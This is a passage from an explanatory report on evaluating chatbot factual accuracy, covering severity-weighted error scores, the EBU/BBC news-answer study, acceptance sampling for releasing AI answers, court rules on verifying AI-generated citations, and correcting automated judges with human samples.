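| 1, 10, 25 | 85 | 87.5 | B |
| 1, 1, 1 (a plain error rate) | 94 | 99.5 | B |

If the other weights stay at 1 and 5, A gets the better score whenever the weight for a critical error is above 20. Choosing that weight means deciding how many wrong dates a town would accept to avoid telling one resident that a poisonous berry is safe, which no statistical method can determine. For a chatbot that answers questions about poisonous plants, even a weight of 25 seems low.

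*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared several sets of weights by drawing two random subsets of 5,000 translations and checking whether each set of weights ranked them consistently. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable results. Stability is useful, but a stable ranking can still misrepresent how harmful the errors are.

One organisation that Lommel and colleagues describe based its error weights on past decisions. For years, its evaluators had marked the errors in each translation and separately judged, on overall impression, whether it was acceptable. Some translations had failed with two or three errors and others had passed with twenty. The organisation worked out how many errors typically separated a pass from a fail, tried several sets of weights, and kept the set that best matched the evaluators' decisions. It then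 tested the weights on new translations and asked evaluators whether they agreed with the scores. A fact-checking team could do the same with answers that experts have already accepted or rejected. It should settle the weights before it sees results for the systems it wants to compare, or it could choose weights that favour the one it prefers.

Like an error rate, the score also depends on how finely the team splits answers into claims. With the same errors in 400 claims instead of 200, A would score 95.

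### How uncertain a weighted score is

Lommel and colleagues recommend different methods for different sample sizes. Below about 250 words, or 15 to 17 sentences, they consider a score meaningless unless the sample is the entire text. Ordinary MQM scoring suits samples of roughly 500 to 5,000 words. They also cite a 2022 study by Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues, which found that a stable score requires more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. By that standard, much of the range for ordinary scoring is too small, and Lommel and colleagues warn that even 2,000 words leaves significant uncertainty. The lower limits are best read as the smallest samples worth scoring, and scores from samples that small are still imprecise.

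When scoring translations, the European Parliament treats any sample under 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500. This stops one small error from ruining the score of a two-line text, but it doesn't make the score any more certain.

Severity weights add to the uncertainty because a few rare errors account for most of the points lost. If the claims are independent, the standard error is 3.8 points for chatbot A's score and 12.5 for chatbot B's, so the 2.5-point gap between them is no evidence that A is better. Suppose B averages one critical error per 200 claims and makes no other errors. In about 37% of samples of 200 claims, it would make no errors and score 100. In another 37% it would score 87.5, and in the rest it would score 75 or less. Reducing B's standard error to 2.5 points would take about 5,000 claims.

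A's score is also less certain than it looks. The textbook 95% confidence interval runs from about 83 to 97, but it doesn't account for critical errors that A might make that didn't appear in the sample. By the rule of three, finding none in 200 claims is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. At 25 points each, critical errors at that rate would lower A's score by another 37.5 points.

Scores also vary because reviewers grade differently. In *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), annotators independently scored 100 passages of Korean translation, and their scores correlated at 0.57 for fluency, 0.54 for accuracy and 0.34 for style. If a second reviewer downgraded B's one critical error to major, that change alone would raise B's score from 87.5 to 97.5. A team should therefore have a second person grade every error that might be critical, which takes little time because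 there are few of them.

For samples above about 5,000 words, Lommel and colleagues propose a formula that tolerates fewer errors per page as a text gets longer. A large buyer of translations had told them it would fail a one-page text for one major mistranslation, and a seven-page text for three or four rather than seven. Readers lose patience as they meet more errors. The formula may suit a long AI-written report that one person will read from start to finish, but it would be a poor way to measure a chatbot, because the score would fall as the sample grew even if the error rate stayed the same.

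### The European broadcasters' study

The broadcasters' study of chatbots and news, mentioned earlier, shows how much the severity threshold matters. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised it and published the results in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

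The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers to the core questions without knowing which chatbot had written them. For each criterion, they recorded "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as "significant issues" if it could materially mislead the reader, and as "some issues" if it was too minor to do so.

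The EBU and BBC report that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Their published counts give the same comparison for each criterion:

| Criterion | Significant issues | Significant or some issues |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 56% |
| Accuracy, apart from direct quotes | 17% | 48% |
| Enough context | 14% | 45% |
| Opinion kept separate from fact | 6% | 24% |
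| No opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster (2,221 answers) | 6% | 20% |
| Any of the above, or direct quotes | 45% | 81% |

Both columns use the same journalists' ratings. The gap between 45% and 81% consists of nearly 1,000 answers whose worst fault was minor. Counting minor faults less than doubles the rate for sourcing but almost quadruples the rate for mixing opinion with fact.

The threshold can change which chatbot looks better. Gemini had significant accuracy issues in 14% of its answers and Copilot in 18%, but when minor issues are included, the figures are 50% for Gemini and 45% for Copilot. Gemini scores better on accuracy if a significant issue counts more than about twice as much as a minor one, and Copilot scores better if it counts less. Both differences are small, and the one that includes minor issues could be due to chance.

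The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says the chatbots "misrepresent" the news 45% of the time. This overstates the ratings, because an accurate answer also counted towards the 45% if it gave no direct link to a source, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link.

**Limits.** The 45% figure describes these 30 questions, not news questions in general. If the 2,709 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about two points, but there were about 90 answers to each question, so the uncertainty for news questions in general is larger. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so they included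 fewer fast-moving stories, which are harder for chatbots.

The wording of the prompts may have caused some of the errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to Radio France" with no link to Radio France. The EBU and BBC think it may have done this because the prompts asked it to use a particular broadcaster's sources. If so, some of the significant sourcing issues found in 72% of Gemini's answers wouldn't occur in ordinary use.

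The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. With about 120 answers from each, chance would rarely produce rates outside roughly 35% to 55%, so either the chatbots did worse in some languages or some journalists were stricter. The EBU and BBC gave everyone the same definitions and examples but say that differences in interpretation probably contributed. They didn't design the study to compare countries. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they were judging how chatbots used their own work and want regulators to act. Hiding the chatbots' names made the comparison between them fairer but couldn't prevent strictness towards all four.

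News coverage quoted only earlier statements from the companies. A Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2025) said that Reuters had asked the companies for comment. It cited Google's general invitation to send feedback on Gemini, and past statements by OpenAI and Microsoft that they were working on the problem of false answers. The German broadcaster DW quoted OpenAI's statement, made in reply to a smaller BBC study in February, that ChatGPT helped users find publishers' work.

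In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that earlier study to 37% in the second round. The earlier study used paid versions of three of the chatbots, and both samples were small (362 and 237 answers), so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the chatbots improved.

The EBU said in 2025 it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which suggests that no repeat had been published by then. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started its own series of chatbot tests with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, but this is a separate benchmark. All four chatbots have changed since June 2025, so the study's figures are weak evidence of their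 current quality.

### One score or separate rates

A single score is convenient because a manager can follow it from month to month, set a threshold and rank suppliers. To calculate it, a team also has to decide openly how bad each kind of error is. Without agreed weights, people who see a table of separate error rates will each weigh them in their own way.

But the score doesn't show what went wrong, so developers can't tell from it what to fix. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. Its main problem was sourcing, and apart from direct quotes, it had the lowest rate of significant accuracy errors. Copilot was one of the two best at sourcing but the worst at giving enough context, with significant context issues in 23% of its answers. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's short replies.

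*Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* found only mild correlations between accuracy, fluency and style in translations, so any one of them is a weak guide to the others. Error types in sourced answers also seem likely to be only mildly correlated, since a model can cite real, suitable sources and still misreport them. If so, combining the types matters more than it would if they rose and fell together.

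A table of error counts by type and severity, with the rate of critical errors on its own line, is better to publish than a score alone. A team can add a single score for convenience, and readers who disagree with its weights can calculate their own from the table, as the EBU and BBC's tables allow. Readers can't recover the counts from a score, because a score of 90 on 200 claims could come from 20 minor errors, four major ones, or a combination of the two.

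### What a published score should state

Perplexity's website, as quoted in the Reuters report, gave one of its research modes 93.9% for factual accuracy. The European study found significant issues in 30% of answers from Perplexity's free version. The two figures cover different products, and without knowing what Perplexity counted, or how serious an error had to be, a reader can't tell whether they conflict. At a minimum, a published score should come with:

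- the system and version, the dates of the answers, and the population they represent
- how the team chose the sample, and how many answers and claims it contained
- the definition of each error type and severity grade, with an example of each
- the number of errors of each type and severity, before weighting
- the weights, the formula and any pass threshold, and whether the team fixed them in advance
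- a confidence interval that allows for several claims coming from one answer
- who the reviewers were, how often they agreed, and how many claims they couldn't judge

Most of this fits in a short paragraph, such as this one for chatbot A: "We randomly sampled 200 of the chatbot's answers from May and checked one random claim in each, without giving extra weight to claims from longer answers. Two trained reviewers judged every claim against its cited source and agreed on 94% of verdicts (kappa 0.6). They found ten minor errors, two major errors and no critical ones, so the rate of critical errors could be as high as 1.5%. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, fixed in advance, the score is 90 out of 100."

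## Deciding whether to release: checking a sample or checking everything

Suppose Eastmere's chatbot has written 10,000 answers for a public help site, and the town must decide whether to publish them. It can use acceptance sampling, in which reviewers check a random sample and the town accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of faulty answers they find. This usually takes fewer checks than estimating the error rate precisely and comparing it with a limit, because the town only needs a yes or a no.

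### A sample size and a permitted number of errors

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the 1920s, and the US military used it to judge deliveries of equipment. Some tests, such as firing a shell, destroyed the item, so checking every item was impossible. Klie and colleagues proposed using the method for batches of labelled training data, and it is easy to apply to AI answers too.

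A simple plan has two numbers: the sample size n and the permitted number of errors c. Say reviewers check 100 answers and the batch passes if they find no more than two faulty ones. If 1% of a large batch is faulty, the sample contains no errors 36.6% of the time, one error 37.0% of the time and two errors 18.5% of the time, so the batch passes about 92% of the time. The same sum for other error rates gives:

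| Faulty answers in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 42% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

A graph of these figures is called the plan's operating characteristic curve. The chance of passing starts at 100%, stays almost level up to an error rate of about 0.5%, drops steeply between 1% and 4%, and then flattens out towards zero. A perfect plan's curve would drop vertically at the limit, because every better batch would pass and every worse one would fail. Only checking everything without mistakes achieves that, but a larger sample gets closer. With 300 answers and six permitted errors, a batch with 1% errors passes 97% of the time and one with 5% errors passes less than 1% of the time.

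If the town considers a 1% error rate good and 5% unacceptable, the smaller plan has an 8% chance of rejecting a good batch, called the producer's risk, and a 12% chance of passing a bad one, called the consumer's risk. A team can also set the two risks first and search for a plan that meets them. If it wants a producer's risk of at most 5% and a consumer's risk of at most 10%, no plan with two permitted errors works, because the team would have to check at least 105 answers to stop enough bad batches but no more than 82 to pass enough good ones. With three permitted errors, it can check between 132 and 137 answers, so the smallest plan that meets both limits checks 132. Klie and colleagues call the range between 1% and 5% the indifference zone, and the plan offers no guarantee for batches that fall within it.

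With a 12% consumer's risk, the share of accepted batches that are bad can be much higher than 12%, depending on what the system usually produces. If 90 of every 100 batches have 5% errors and the other ten have 1%, about 11 bad batches and nine good ones will pass, so more than half of the accepted batches are bad. A team also can't draw a new sample each time a batch fails, because a batch with 5% errors would then have a 47% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

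Reviewers' mistakes also change a batch's chance of passing. If reviewers catch 70% of faulty answers and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones, a batch with 1% errors appears to have 2.7%, and its chance of passing falls from 92% to 49%. If an expert removes the false alarms, that chance rises to 97%, but a batch with 5% errors now passes 32% of the time because the reviewers still miss 30% of errors. A team that knows its reviewers miss errors should allow fewer errors in the sample or check more answers.

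The plan also assumes that errors are independent. For this reason, Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole sentences or images rather than the individual labels within them, and a fact-checking team should likewise sample whole answers.

### Stopping early

Under the plan with 100 answers, reviewers can stop at the third error because the batch has already failed. At an error rate of 5%, they would reach the third error after about 60 answers on average. Sequential plans also let reviewers stop early when a batch looks good.

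Abraham Wald worked out the standard version during the Second World War. For the same limits and risks as the 132-answer plan, the checker keeps a score that starts at zero, subtracting one point for each correct answer and adding 39 for each error. The batch passes if the score falls to −55 and fails if it rises to 71. So it passes after 55 correct answers in a row, or after 95 answers with one error, and it fails if two of the first nine answers are wrong.

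The points reflect how strongly each result suggests that the batch is bad. An error is five times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 1%, while a correct answer is only slightly less likely (0.95 against 0.99). On a logarithmic scale, one error offsets about 39 correct answers. The two risks the team has accepted determine the two stopping points, which move further apart if the team accepts less risk.

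On average this takes roughly 80 checks for a batch with 1% errors and 70 for one with 5%, compared with 132 for the fixed plan. It takes longest when the error rate is about 2.5%, because the score's gains and losses then cancel out. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the fixed plan's sample size and using that plan's limit to decide.

They calculate that, for batches of 1,000 items, acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. They also ran 1,000 simulations on each of two text datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003 has errors in 6.4% of its sentences, and IMDB, a set of film reviews, has 2.0% wrong labels. The strict setting treats a 1% error rate as good and 3% as bad, and the relaxed one uses 2% and 5%.

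| Dataset and setting | Checks to estimate the rate | Checks with a fixed plan | Average checks with a sequential plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |

The sequential plan saved between 40% and almost 90% of the checks that the estimate needed. It saved most on CoNLL 2003, which is so far over the limit that checking a few dozen sentences is usually enough to decide. The fixed plan saved at most 31%, and in one case it needed more checks than the estimate did. These comparisons depend on the precision required of the estimate, which was ±1 percentage point in the strict setting and ±2 in the relaxed one.

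A sequential plan requires fewer checks, but the team learns little about the actual error rate. Dividing errors by checks when the plan stops gives a biased estimate, because an unlucky run of early errors can end the checking before better results balance it. A team that has to publish an error rate, or wants to know whether its system is improving, should check the larger sample.

The limits also have to suit what current systems can do. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported statements when summarising a document. In October 2026, the rates for the latest Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. At 6.5%, a batch of summaries would pass the plan with 100 checks and two permitted errors about 4% of the time. A team using such a model to summarise documents would reject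 nearly every batch and learn only that it needs a better system or a looser limit.

### The answers nobody checked

A pass doesn't correct anything outside the sample. If 1% of Eastmere's 10,000 answers are faulty, the reviewers will find about one of the 100 faulty answers, and the other 99 or so will go to the public.

Rejected batches are different. The team can fix the system and generate new answers, which need a fresh sample, or it can check every answer in the batch and correct the errors. Factories call the second approach rectifying inspection. If reviewers catch everything they look at, it limits how many errors get through in the long run, whatever the system produces:

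| Faulty answers before checking | Average share still faulty at release | Average number checked per batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | about 900 |
| 2% | 1.3% | about 3,300 |
| 3% | 1.2% | about 5,800 |
| 5% | 0.6% | about 8,800 |

Users see the most errors when a little over 2% of the system's answers are faulty. Worse batches nearly always fail the sample check, so reviewers check every answer and correct the faulty ones. The average share of faulty answers at release never exceeds about 1.4%, although the amount of checking rises steeply as the system gets worse. The share can be higher if reviewers miss errors. If they catch 70% of errors, checking every answer in a batch that started at 5% faulty would still leave 1.5% faulty.

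Live chat has no batch to hold back, because residents read the answers right away. The town could treat each day's log as a batch, but rejecting it could lead only to corrections and apologies. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the Bell engineers, published a plan for production lines with the same problem. Inspectors start by checking every item. After a set number of good items in a row, they switch to checking a random fraction, and as soon as they find a fault, they go back to checking every item.

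Reviewers could check every answer until 100 in a row are good, then check one in ten until they find a faulty one, then return to checking every answer. Under this plan, they would check about 23% of answers if 1% were faulty, and about 95% if 5% were. The workload therefore rises as quality falls, without anyone having to define a batch.

The plan assumes that items can wait for inspection, but a chatbot's user expects a reply within seconds. Reviewers in the 2023 audit of AI search engines needed about four minutes per answer. For live chat, continuous sampling is therefore better used to warn of errors than to hold answers for inspection. When errors appear, the town can switch off the affected topic or pass those questions to staff until reviewers find no errors in a new run of answers. Checking every live answer before the user sees it requires a program, with people handling only the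 answers it holds back.

### Courts that require every citation to be checked

A sample is of little use to someone who will rely on one particular document. Suppose a legal brief has 30 citations and one is fabricated. A lawyer who checks ten at random will miss it two times in three. The lawyer would have to check 29 to have a 95% chance of catching it, so it makes sense to check all 30.

In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from six western and central states, proposed a rule that would require filers who used AI to certify that a human had checked their documents. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, says the human must have verified that every cited authority exists, that the quotations are accurate, that the citations and legal analysis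 are sound, and that the document meets procedural and ethical requirements.

The Tenth Circuit has since adopted a rule that lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they break the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, or decide the appeal against them. It can also fine them or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees. The court published its 2027 rules on 20 November, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page.

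Lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, but the clerk of the court told Reuters that the new rule was needed because the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that didn't meet the existing requirements. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel had issued its own general order a year earlier, *In re* (2025), on the grounds that chatbots lack the guarantees of accuracy and reliability that legal writing requires. Connecticut's state judges adopted a rule at least as strict in 2026. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that filers must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI tools produce, and can lose their case if they don't.

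In 2024, the Fifth Circuit dropped a proposed rule on generative AI after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The proposal, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, would have made filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. An article in the National Law Review argues that such certificates "change paperwork, not practice", because lawyers sign them after the work is done and nothing forces them to check first. It proposes that courts require filers to link every citation to an authoritative source.

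Mandatory links seem to be the stronger safeguard against fabricated cases, because a filer can't link to a case that doesn't exist, and a judge's clerk can test each link in seconds. Links do less to ensure that a case supports the claim it is cited for, as Lexis+ AI's answer about a fictional judge showed. A certificate also covers support, but it works only if the person who signs it has read the cases. Courts could easily require both.

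It is hard to tell how much difference such rules make. Hobbs and Hinson cite a database kept by the data consultant Damien Charlotin that, by November 2026, listed 2,292 court cases in more than 40 countries involving fabricated or suspect AI content. Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen the number of such cases fall this year and credits greater awareness and better models. The Tenth Circuit's rule cannot explain the fall because it had not yet taken effect.

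Academic publishing relies more on the author's word. Hobbs and Hinson, for example, state in their paper that they used AI assistants and that every reference "was checked against its source". The value of such a statement depends on how well the references were checked, and when. Topaz nearly published a false reference from a chatbot he had used to polish his text. Authors should therefore check the final version, after the last edit that involved AI.

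### Which check failed

In several court cases, the record shows where the checking failed. The Tenth Circuit's first such case was *Moore v. City of Del City*, in December 2025. CaseMine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice* describes how the court identified eleven case citations in the brief of a woman representing herself in an employment dispute. She had checked neither that the cases existed nor that the real ones supported her argument. *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, decided in February 2026, was apparently the second case in which the court addressed false AI-generated material (Colorado Politics, 2026).

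In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two California immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months after they signed and filed briefs containing AI hallucinations. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, they admitted that they had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers, which the court called an "extraordinary confession". Delegating the check to someone competent may not be enough either, judging by the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026).

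Very little checking would have prevented some of these failures. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, which Hobbs and Hinson recount, a federal court sanctioned three lawyers in 2025 after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool proved fictitious. Looking up any two of the nine would have exposed the problem. But two lookups would probably miss a single false citation among nine, and a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 in 2026 for just one citation to a non-existent case.

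An English case shows that a failed check can be hard to reconstruct. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had decided to continue prosecuting a child, and the child's lawyers challenged that decision in the High Court. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports the judgment, EWHC 2778 (Admin). A senior prosecutor's written record of the CPS's decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which both sides came to agree does not exist.

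The prosecutor said the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The child's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in the record weren't in that case either. If they were right, the corrected citation would pass the existence check but fail the support check. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, because the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and they had already rejected the criticisms of those principles. In the terms used for AI answers, the claims could not be verified from the cited source, but the court decided the point on whether they were true.

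The case shows only that nobody had confirmed the citation to *R v J* before the prosecutor relied on it. The court did not say how the citation got into the record, so the case is not evidence of an AI error. The CPS had admitted in July 2026 to putting AI-hallucinated cases before the same court in an extradition appeal. Those errors came to light before the hearing and didn't affect the judgment.

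### Weighing cost against harm

Hobbs and Hinson argue for checking every claim every time. They describe an AI-drafted message from their own company that credited a lawyer with an appeal he had written about but never litigated. The message read naturally and went out unchecked. They conclude that a safeguard can't depend on a tired person remembering to check. They have an interest in that conclusion because they sell software for this purpose. In their own test, the software caught only 77% of unsupported claims on average, so it can miss errors even when it is run on every claim.

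A rough calculation can show when complete checking by people is worth it. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, s the share of errors that reviewers catch, H the average cost of an error that reaches a user, and k the cost of checking one answer. Checking every answer pays for itself when

p × s × H > k

Say a check costs $2, reviewers catch 70% of errors and 2% of answers are wrong. Checking every answer is then worth the cost if the average error does more than about $143 of harm. A wrong opening time for a park does much less harm than that, while a wrong answer about a poisonous berry does much more. For a lawyer who risks a $5,000 fine, checking every citation is worth the cost even if only one in 1,750 is fabricated, without counting the damage to the client.

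The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a similar rule to argue that a factory should inspect either everything or nothing. He would be right if a team knew p exactly, because a sample would then only waste money. But the team doesn't know p, and it can change with a new model or a new kind of question. Sampling is worthwhile because it shows whether p is above or below the threshold. It can also show what goes wrong, so that developers can fix the cause instead of correcting individual answers.

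Sampling also makes better use of scarce reviewers. A specialist who examines 300 answers closely may learn more about a system than a tired team that skims 10,000. But a sample can easily miss rare, dangerous errors. By the rule of three, if a sample of 300 answers contains no such errors, a batch of 10,000 could still contain up to about 100.

Most systems answer both harmless and risky questions, so a team can check every risky answer and sample the rest. Eastmere's chatbot gave 100,000 answers last month, and 2,000 of them were about poisonous plants. At four minutes each, checking every answer would take about 6,700 hours a month, while checking only the plant answers would take about 130. The town could have staff approve each plant answer before the resident sees it, about 67 a day, and rely on samples for bus times and opening hours.

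## Combining human checks with automated judges

Eastmere's staff can't check 100,000 answers a month, but an automated judge can. The judge can flag the claims most likely to be wrong, so that reviewers check only those. A team can also combine the judge's verdicts on every claim with human verdicts on a random sample, which can give a more precise estimate of the error rate than the human verdicts alone.

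Checking only the claims that the judge flags can't give an error rate by itself, because reviewers never see the errors that the judge missed. The share of claims flagged isn't a safe substitute, because it equals the true error rate only if the number of false alarms happens to match the number of missed errors.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The team can measure the judge's mistakes by having people check a random subset of the same claims. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If each verdict counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

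error rate = judge's average over all claims + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) over the human-checked claims

Suppose the judge checks 10,000 of the chatbot's claims and flags 600 of them (6%), and reviewers check a random 400 of the 10,000:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find an error | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| People find no error | 4 | 366 | 370 |
| Total | 24 | 376 | 400 |

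The difference between the verdicts is +1 for ten claims, −1 for four and 0 for the rest, so it averages 6 ÷ 400, or 1.5%. Adding this to the judge's 6% gives 7.5%.

The 400 human verdicts alone also give 7.5% (30 ÷ 400), so here the judge's contribution is precision. With N for the number of claims the judge checked and n for the number people checked, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (variance of judge's verdicts ÷ N) + (variance of differences ÷ n)

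That is 0.0564 ÷ 10,000 + 0.0348 ÷ 400, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.9 points. The margin from the human verdicts alone is 2.6 points, and people would have to check about 750 claims to reduce it to 1.9. (Both margins are wider if several claims come from the same answer.)

The judge helps because it shows whether the sample is typical. Suppose that, by chance, the 400 claims had included four more errors that both the judge and the reviewers caught. The human verdicts alone would then give 8.5%. But the judge would have flagged 7% of the sample, compared with 6% of all claims, which suggests that the sample contains too many errors. The combined estimate corrects for this difference and would still be 7.5%.

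The method works only if chance selects the human-checked claims and reviewers give their verdicts before they see the judge's.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human verdicts alone. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the combined estimate and the human-only one. The best weight for the combined estimate is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts times (1 + n ÷ N) (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*). If the judge's verdicts are uncorrelated with the human ones, this weight is zero. In the example, it is 0.78, and the margin falls to 1.8 points.

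Other methods model the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct its rate, as the Rogan–Gladen formula does for reviewers. Those two figures are uncertain when there are few human verdicts, so Shen, Balashankar and colleagues restrict them to a plausible range in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). This reduces variance but can add some bias. In their tests, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence.

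That uncertainty can decide whether a batch passes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether an error rate is below a limit. Suppose Eastmere's limit is 10% and the town accepts a 5% risk of passing a batch at that limit. If it knew exactly how often its judge catches errors and raises false alarms, it could release a batch in which the judge flags up to about 7.2% of claims. But it has to estimate those rates from the 400 checked claims, only 30 of which are errors. Allowing for the uncertainty in those estimates lowers the cut-off to slightly under 6.0%, so the batch narrowly fails although its estimated error rate is 7.5%. Feng and colleagues also show that this test beats one that uses human verdicts alone only if the judge is good enough.

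### How many human checks to plan

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to plan the number of human checks in advance. The judge first rates every item, and people then rate a subset. The team sets each item's chance of selection for that subset.

The estimate starts with a prediction, based on the judge's rating, of how a person would rate each item. For the items that people did rate, it adds the difference between their rating and the prediction, divided by the item's chance of selection. This estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The team sets the selection chances, so the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are poor. If every item has the same chance of selection and the judge's verdict serves as the prediction, the result is the formula used for Eastmere.

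How much human work the judge saves depends on R², the squared correlation between human ratings and the predictions. It is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. If a team would need n* human ratings without a judge, and the judge rates N items, Kim's variance formula implies that it needs:

n = n* × (1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × n* ÷ N)

For example, a team that would have needed 200 human ratings needs only 65 if R² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items. Having the judge rate more items helps less and less, because n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. Eastmere's judge has an R² of 0.53, so it can save at most 53% of the human checks. Arawjo suggests a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

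The team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, it will plan too few checks. If R² were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 ratings would be worth about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. Counting the judge's verdicts as human ratings is a worse mistake. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this overstates a study's ability to detect a difference, so the team plans too small a sample.

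An automated judge may predict human judgments well on some kinds of item and badly on others. Kim cites research in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. The two-stage design assigns more human checks to the kinds of item the judge predicts badly, which is a form of stratified sampling.

In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 items in each of two groups, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 items in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Rating the same fraction of both groups would take about 101, so the saving is small. It rises to 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, but is barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. The method mainly protects against a bad allocation. For example,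 rating 150 items in the first group and 45 in the second would give the same precision but take about twice as many ratings.

Eastmere could use the judge's verdicts to define the groups. Flagged claims are harder to predict, because one in six is a false alarm, while only about 3% of passed claims are wrong. The most precise way to split 400 checks is about 52 flagged claims and 348 passed ones, which reduces the margin of error to 1.7 points. Flagged claims then make up 13% of the checks, more than twice their share of all claims.

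### Limits on what judges can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if an automated judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with human ones can reduce the required number of human labels by more than half. This holds no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily save much human work, since high agreement is easy to reach when errors are rare. Eastmere's judge agrees with people on 96.5% of claims but cuts the work by only slightly more than half at best. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models then available judged much weaker ones.

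A judge that agrees closely with people can also be substantially biased. If it agrees with them on 95% of claims, its mistakes could all be false alarms or all be missed errors, so its estimate of a system's error rate could be five points too high or too low. If the bias differs between two systems, the judge could rank them wrongly even when their true error rates are almost ten points apart. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in which a judge grades models better than itself on yes-or-no questions, using its own answers as the key. A model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Better models lose more points this way, so the ranking is reversed.

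Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove this bias, and it can make a false difference between two systems look convincing. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement between judge and people was "almost perfect". Researchers often cite such agreement as a reason to analyse the judge's scores directly.

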